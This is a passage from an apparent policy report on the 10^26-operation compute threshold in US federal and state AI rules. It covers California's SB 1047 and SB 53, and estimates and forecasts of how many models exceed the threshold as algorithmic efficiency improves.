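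The proposal kept 10^26 for models and 10^20 per second for clusters. It changed one technical condition, setting the minimum network speed for clusters at 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department's staff had evidently reviewed the interim conditions and decided to keep the compute figures. They said they expected to update the conditions as technology advanced. The rule was still only a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

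A week before leaving office, the Biden administration used the number again, this time in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) set out the AI Diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of certain closed (unpublished) models. If training such a model had taken more than 10^26 operations, a company would have needed a licence or an exemption to send its parameters abroad, a much heavier burden than filing a quarterly report.

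Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Under Trump, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. No federal rule using 10^26 remained in force, so whether the figure stayed in US law depended on the states.

### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

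Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, which appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

In 2024 the two tests covered almost the same training runs, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. As chips improved, the cost test would in effect have raised the compute threshold automatically. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a run that cost $140 million in 2024 costs about $72 million two years later and is no longer covered. By then a developer would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold, and about 2.7 × 10^26 two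 years after that. The bill also adjusted the dollar amount for inflation, which would have raised the number of operations needed a little further.

Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have created a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute figure is three-tenths of the main threshold, close to the one-third of the original model's training compute that the European Commission chose in 2025. From January 2027, a state agency could have replaced both compute figures by regulation.

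Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have needed protection against intruders, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would not have been allowed to release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

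SB 1047 used the figure as a trigger for precautions, and a developer that took them could have trained and released a model of any size. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz attacked the figure on a podcast, asking what would happen if a model that size was needed to cure cancer, which would be a good objection to a ceiling but not to a trigger. He had a stronger complaint that such requirements favour the few large companies that can afford to meet them, although the bill would not have applied to a startup until it spent $100 million on a single training run.

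Wiener defended the threshold in a letter to Horowitz's firm, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* He argued that testers had already examined public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that 10^26 was a clear way to exclude models known to lack them. This is better than the explanation officials gave in 2023 because it refers to evidence about what models could do. But the evidence concerned models that existed in 2024. It could not show that a later model, trained with the same compute and better methods, would be equally harmless, and it did not show that danger began anywhere near 10^26.

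### Newsom's objection to size

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the July analysis of the next bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints much of his veto message. Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic functions, and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

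Lighter duties would ease the burden on harmless large models but do nothing about dangerous small ones. Biden's order had partly covered the small ones by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 left that threshold out.

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on frontier models. Their June 2025 report did not recommend 10^26 or any other figure. The group agreed that a single metric is inadequate because different systems present different risks. It cited the other criteria in Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act as an example of a more flexible approach. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the numbers and replace the metrics.

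LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, had made a similar case in its comments on the group's draft. It argued that every fixed threshold will eventually become obsolete, so the ability to update it quickly should be central to the law's design. For now, it preferred thresholds that combine compute with other measures over thresholds based on the developer. SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a developer threshold.

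### What counts towards 10^26 in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built only to design proteins would fall outside the law however much compute it used, so the law does not address Newsom's concern about specialised models.

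Biden's order referred only to the compute a model "was trained using", without explaining whether later stages counted. SB 53 explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning before releasing it, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the law does not apply. If the company later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. Unlike the European guidelines, the statute does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

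It is also less clear than SB 1047 about models that pass from one company to another. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition. On the most natural reading, a small firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly is not a frontier developer, because somebody else supplied nearly all the compute. The case is harder if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, but neither company used 10^26. SB 1047's separate figure for fine-tuning would not have settled this case, because it applied only when the original model was already covered.

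### Two tiers of duties

SB 53 puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | Basic facts: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
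| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from using models inside the company | None | Send summaries of assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
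| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The safety framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Each company uses the framework to set its own capability thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a risk. The compute threshold serves as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed, but SB 53 largely lets the companies choose the tests that follow and judge the results.

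The civil penalty is a weak point in the lower tier because it applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded new company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before earning any revenue and then fail to report an incident. It would be breaking the law but would not face this fine. Employees who suffered retaliation could still sue it.

### How the bill changed on the way

When Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, the bill's only threshold was training compute. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* said the bill would apply only to a small number of well-resourced companies, but the text had no test of a company's resources. That month, the Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to protect startups and required yearly independent audits starting in 2030.

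In its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that later amendments narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. They raised the revenue test to $500 million, created the lower tier for developers that met only the compute test, removed the audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk in one respect, since the July version had required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

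The amendments also took away the Attorney General's power to redefine the law's scope by regulation. Under the final text, California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure. The working group had asked for a law that could be updated easily, but SB 53 is harder to update than both SB 1047 and its own earlier draft.

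The department will face the same conflict as the European Commission. It is instructed to keep the law focused on models at the frontier, which favours a higher threshold, but the committee wanted a review partly because more efficient training may call for a lower one.

### One choice and several copies

The wording of California's bills shows that the state took its number from Biden's order. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 1047 and SB 53 repeat the phrase. SB 1047 also copied the order's definition of a computing cluster almost word for word, including the figures of 100 gigabits and 10^20 operations per second. In July 2025 the Assembly committee noted that the 10^26 threshold was ten times the EU's figure and matched one of the tests in SB 1047, but it did not estimate what models above the threshold could do.

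Both committee analyses, CIO Dive and ABC News wrongly describe 10^26 as operations per second. Reaching that speed would take around 100 billion H100s. The statute uses the correct unit, so the mistake has no legal effect, but it suggests that the number had become familiar enough for people to repeat it without working through the arithmetic.

Other governments have also adopted the 10^26 figure. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses it and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a version with SB 1047's $100 million cost test, and Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident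 reporting. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26.

Lawmakers have good reasons to copy a threshold. A developer that operates in several places can do one calculation for all of them, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to follow any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. State lawmakers also made their own choices, mostly about the second test. California changed that test from $100 million in training costs to $100 million in revenue and then to $500 million in revenue, while keeping the compute threshold at 10^26.

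The federal government chose 10^26 to get early warning of the next generation of models, a reason that applied less well when California adopted the figure. In October 2023, 10^26 lay above every known model, and as late as September 2024 ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached it. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, developers had probably released several models that did, so California's definition covered the current generation.

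## Which models does each figure capture?

Epoch AI publishes the fullest public count, listing 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so both numbers are almost certainly too low for the end of 2026.

Twelve developers appear on the list, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. The only European models are two from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, as Erben and colleagues recommended that year, neither Mistral model would have exceeded it.

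The table shows where some of the better-known models fall. For those above 10^25, it includes Epoch's confidence label for each estimate.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek (China) | 1.0 × 10^24 | |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 6.3 × 10^24 | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba (China) | 7.9 × 10^24 | |
| **10^25: EU threshold** | | | |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei (China) | 1.1 × 10^25 | High-precision |
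| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu (China) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| **10^26: California and New York** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |

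The best-known Chinese open-weight models of that period, whose parameters anyone can download, fall below the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, is a post-trained version of V3. Four Chinese models are above 10^25, including Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus, which their developers offered as online services. Epoch's list is too old to show whether the Chinese open-weight models of 2026 exceed the threshold.

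A regulator's count would differ from Epoch's. Three of the 33 models generate video, and it is unclear whether the EU would treat them as general-purpose models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch listed it. The AI Act also doesn't apply to models offered only in China.

### How outsiders arrive at a number

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it. It starts with recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips. It then checks test leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Epoch looks more closely at any model that scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

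The best estimates use the two methods described earlier: multiplying parameters by tokens, or chips by running time. Sometimes the only evidence is the training cost. For Mistral Large, Epoch divided the reported cost by a cloud company's rental price. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". From these it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

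When there are no such clues, Epoch estimates a model's undisclosed compute from its test scores. For each test, it takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model it is estimating, and uses the median across all the tests. Epoch produced its figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus this way.

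Epoch checked the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method put two models above the European threshold when they were below it. Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25 when Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

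A developer with efficient methods gets high scores from little compute, so estimates based on scores will overstate how much compute it used. Epoch tried to reduce this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores, because that model came out later than the others and newer methods would have made the estimate too high. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are even harder to estimate this way, because they raise their scores by using extra compute on each answer.

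Epoch labels only nine of the 33 entries high-precision and another ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute estimate, and Epoch includes them because the models perform well and their developers own enough chips. Epoch also lists 22 models that might exceed 10^25 but probably don't.

Some entries near the threshold depend on judgement. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch entered the model at 1.0 × 10^25, because it outperformed its predecessor and so had probably used at least as much compute. That seems reasonable for research, but it would be a weak basis for telling a company that it has broken the law.

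### A forecast from April 2025

As training runs grow, more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will. It starts from Epoch's figures for April 2025, which showed about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, but it doesn't name the two. The one besides Grok-3 can't have been Claude Opus 4, which was released in May. It was perhaps GPT-4.5, which Epoch's later list puts below that threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25. When the count is this small, revising one estimate can halve it.

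Their method treats the world's AI computing as a budget and asks how many models of each size it will pay for:

1. They project the total compute used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the first three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. The rest goes to answering users, research experiments and other work.
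3. They divide the training budget by model size, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90 percent of it, the next tenfold band gets about 9 percent, and so on down.
4. They assume that the largest model takes between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training budget, which fixes the size of each band.
5. They fill each band with randomly drawn models until its budget runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

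The table summarizes 1,000 runs of this procedure, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. It gives the range containing the middle 90 percent of results, with the median in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so each year's count includes models released in earlier years.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 (45) | 3–11 (7) |
| 2026 | 51–119 (77) | 12–38 (24) |
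| 2027 | 76–201 (117) | 27–81 (47) |
| 2028 | 103–306 (165) | 45–148 (81) |

Both the total number of models and the number of new ones grow every year. Going by the medians, about 22 models cross 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A regulator that hires enough staff to examine the new models in 2025 would have more than twice as many to examine in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 percent range. They consider this strong support for the forecast, but it seems weaker because they had used the same years to set up the model. Some of the assumptions rest on only six data points.

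The forecasts also count only "notable" models, which Epoch records because they are widely cited or used, expensive, historically significant or the best at something. This leaves out few models near the frontier but many far behind it. By 2028, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be quite ordinary, so the forecast for that threshold is more likely to be too low.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published five weeks later, instead began by projecting the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then estimated how many other models would come close to that size. Its central forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for almost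 the same date in 2027 is close to Epoch's 30, but both forecasts use the same database, so any errors in it would affect both.

There is little evidence so far for checking either forecast. Epoch's database had 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and its later list had 33, which already exceeds the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. At that pace, the count would have ended the year fairly close to their median of 45. Two models were above 10^26, one short of the bottom of the range for that threshold, with half a year to go.

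The forecast that 51 to 119 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 is still a reasonable guide. The forecast that 12 to 38 will exceed 10^26 is more doubtful, because Anthropic has since revealed that many of its models used less compute than outsiders believed.

### A line that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which they call "frontier-connected". A regulator might identify the largest model trained so far every three months and cover any new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. In their median forecast, such a rule would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. Erben and colleagues suggested a similar rule to the European Commission.

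The count stays level because the threshold grows with the budget. Suppose the largest model takes a share *s* of the year's training compute, and that models within a factor of ten of it are on average a fraction *f* of its size. Those models get about 90 percent of the training compute, so their number is roughly

0.9 ÷ (s × f).

With *s* at 16 percent, about the middle value that Kumar and Manning use, and *f* at 0.4, the result is 14 models. The total budget cancels out, so the result is still 14 if the world's computing grows tenfold and both fractions stay the same. The same growth would put many more models above a fixed threshold.

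The steadiness of this count is therefore largely an assumption. The count falls if training becomes more concentrated in one or two giant runs and rises if more companies catch up with the leader. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range for a single year runs from 6 or 7 models to as many as 35. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator could plan around those numbers much more easily than around a count that keeps climbing, but it could not expect the same workload every year.

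A relative threshold would also let one company's training run change the threshold for every other company. On Epoch's estimates, the model trained with the most compute before February 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25. A threshold of a tenth of that, 5.0 × 10^24, would have covered both Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. When xAI released Grok-3, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. It would then no longer have covered a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly five times as much as Qwen2.5 72B. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that whether this makes sense depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier.

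The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest training run used. If its estimate were off by a factor of two, the threshold would be off by a factor of two for every developer.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. These included models that advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan's article on measuring capabilities, which credits rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models.

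*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

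Anthropic had been calling since June for a lower compute threshold for large developers, as 机器之心 notes, and these facts support its case. But the company knows its own training runs and would gain little from understating them to regulators who may be able to check.

The disclosure did not give totals for individual models or identify which ones were below 10^26. Anthropic sells its models in several sizes, with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus below the top-end Fable, and the smaller sizes alone could make up the "most" in the disclosure. The statement would still be true if every Fable model were above 10^26, as long as some of the models that advanced the frontier came from the smaller sizes.

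Anthropic did not fully explain how it counted, either. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. That does not settle whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts when the data are private, or how Anthropic treats a model that starts from the parameters of an earlier one. A model might therefore be below 10^26 by Anthropic's method and above it by the Commission's.

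### Why the estimates were too high

An outsider's estimate can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from public clues, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of its Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, he used a figure four times lower in a reply to backslashN. That figure, about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is below the American threshold.

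His inputs changed less than the total did. Nesov infers a model's size partly from what Anthropic charges for using it, together with assumptions about profit margins and how efficiently the chips run. He first arrived at about 650 billion active parameters, with 120 training tokens for each. His new guess is about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. If *r* is the number of tokens per parameter, then D = r × N and the formula for training compute becomes

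C ≈ 6 × r × N².

The old inputs give 3.0 × 10^26 and the new ones 7.3 × 10^25. Because the parameter count is squared, reducing it by less than a third halves the total, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. Both sets of inputs are guesses that Anthropic has not confirmed.

Anthropic's spending would not have shown whether it had exceeded the threshold. Epoch's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so that quarter's spending could have paid for around 70. Outsiders often take a company's ability to afford such a run as a sign that it has done one, and Epoch's speculative entries rely on this kind of reasoning.

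Kumar and Manning's forecast has a similar weakness. They predict total computing and assume that about 90 percent of the training budget goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If leading developers put more of their computing into experiments and serving customers, or train many mid-sized models, the same total produces fewer models above 10^26. The count for 2026 is therefore more likely to be in the lower part of their range, or below it. This is a guess based on one company's statement, and OpenAI, Google and xAI may be training on a larger scale.

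The disclosure affects the European count less. If a model that outsiders estimated at 3 × 10^26 really took 7.5 × 10^25, it drops out of the American count but is still far above the European threshold of 10^25. The models most likely to drop out of the European count are those that outsiders had estimated at slightly above 10^25.

It also casts doubt on one of the two entries above 10^26 on Epoch's list, the speculative figure for Claude Opus 4. Epoch reasoned that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might match the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's statement covers only models released in 2026, so it does not show whether the estimate for Opus 4, a 2025 model, is right. If that estimate was too high in the same way, Grok-3 was the only model on the list above the threshold that California adopted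 in September 2025.

A relative threshold would not have avoided this problem. If another company trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, would be below it.

### One model under two laws

The gap between the two legal thresholds therefore matters more than it seemed to when outsiders assumed that frontier models were well above both. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and plans no large post-training run. The model is at nine times the EU threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. But the model falls outside California's SB 53, and if the developer has trained nothing larger, it is not a frontier developer under that law.

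The developer then decides to improve the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP and costs about $28 million at the earlier price. Halfway through, the total passes 10^26, which brings the model under SB 53, and it ends at 1.1 × 10^26. The model's category in the EU does not change. If the developer had intended from the start to use the full 1.1 × 10^26, it would probably have been a frontier developer in California as soon as pre-training began.

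A public count could easily miss a model that crosses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations only through post-training. In its forecast, Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, and looks for new training runs above the threshold. Even an estimate centred on a true value of 1.1 × 10^26 would range from 5 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26, given the average error of Epoch's score-based method. California would need the developer's own records to find out whether SB 53 applies.

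## How fast does better efficiency make a fixed figure out of date?

A fixed number of training operations becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. Most estimates for language models put this improvement at a factor of two to ten a year. If the factor is three, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 needed only about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. If the factor is six, it needed about 4 × 10^23. Both results are below the European threshold as well as the American one.

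### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer needs less training compute to reach the same capability. If a model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train last year, and a developer can now train an equally capable one with 2 × 10^24, efficiency has tripled. The gain may come from a better network design, a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, cleaner data or a better balance between parameters and tokens. Faster chips do not count, because they change the price of an operation but not the number of operations.

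Retraining every old model with new methods would cost far too much, so researchers mostly infer the rate of improvement from existing models. In an early estimate for image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

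The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.83 a year, and put the total efficiency gain at a factor of 22,000. Spread evenly over eleven years, that total implies a factor closer to 2.5 a year. The estimate is uncertain because developers tended to adopt better methods and larger compute budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly factor to two.

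A newer estimate tries to separate compute from methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The original GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that, among models built to the same recipe, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

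capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation came in four sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences between the sizes should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of that improvement, a developer can reach the same capability while lowering the natural logarithm of its compute by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about six, the developer needs only about one-sixth of the compute.

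The weakest part of the estimate is k. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of progress of a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With statistical error included, their range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those models scored highest, and got about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

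Some estimates are higher still, such as the one in the title of a December 2025 LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A commenter objected that the number depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using a great deal of compute. But the commenter granted that after an inefficient model appears, the next models to match it will need far less compute. So if a regulator bases a threshold on how much compute one inefficient model used, the figure may be out of date within months.

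A faster rate of decline, in the price of running a model, often comes up in the same discussions. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price users pay to reach a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and smaller models both lower that price, so the 13-fold figure does not measure how quickly training compute requirements fall.

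### How quickly the compute needed falls

If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = C ÷ g^t.

The time for the requirement to fall tenfold is ln 10 ÷ ln g. The table gives this time for g = 3, close to the 2024 estimate, and g = 6, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues.

| | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
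| Time for it to fall tenfold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| What needed 10^26 in October 2023 needs, in December 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| What needed 10^25 in December 2023 needs, in December 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Efficiency gains therefore close the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in one to two years. At the faster rate, a developer could now use 4.6 × 10^22 operations to match a 2023 model trained right at the European threshold. That is less than half the 10^23 operations that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

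At the chip speed and price used earlier, the cost of matching a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations falls from about $140 million to $4.6 million if g is three and $540,000 if g is six. Small differences in g have large effects because the formula compounds them, and the published range is wide. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, where g is 50, a tenfold fall takes seven months, while at the bottom it never happens.

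The calculation also assumes that the developer in 2026 knows the best current methods, many of which companies keep secret, and that g is the same from year to year and for large and small training runs. The starting point is partly hypothetical. No known model had reached 10^26 in October 2023, so "what needed 10^26" means the model that somebody could have built with that much compute and the methods of the time.

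Some evidence suggests that the rate is not constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The index reflects growth in compute as well as better methods, so it can't be used to derive a new value of g. But a change that large makes it risky to apply a rate from 2012–2023 to 2026.

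### Gains that grow with scale

The assumption that small and large runs benefit equally from better efficiency looks weaker. Ho and colleagues made it because they lacked the data to test it, and they warn that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, ran experiments to test it.

The researchers began with a small version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time. Most changes made little difference. The best each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The improvements also overlapped, so the combined gain was only a little over a third of the product of the separate gains. Even with other studies' estimates for better data and other advances included, the total gain at small scale stayed below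 a factor of 100, compared with the 2024 estimate of 22,000 for the same period.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, a type of network common in language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Scaling laws explain how this can happen. Suppose, with invented exponents, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.08) under an old method and C^(−0.10) under a new one, where C is training compute. To match an old run of size C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^0.8, so the old method's compute divided by the new method's grows as C^0.2. This ratio rises by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in scale and about 16 with a millionfold increase, so an improvement that hardly matters in a university laboratory can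 make a decisive difference at a frontier company.

Extending their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year:

- The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- Another 3.7 comes from training on more data for each parameter. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws had led developers to use too little, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.
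- The improvements that help equally at every scale add 2.6.

In logarithmic terms, 88 percent of the progress came from the two changes whose value depends on scale.

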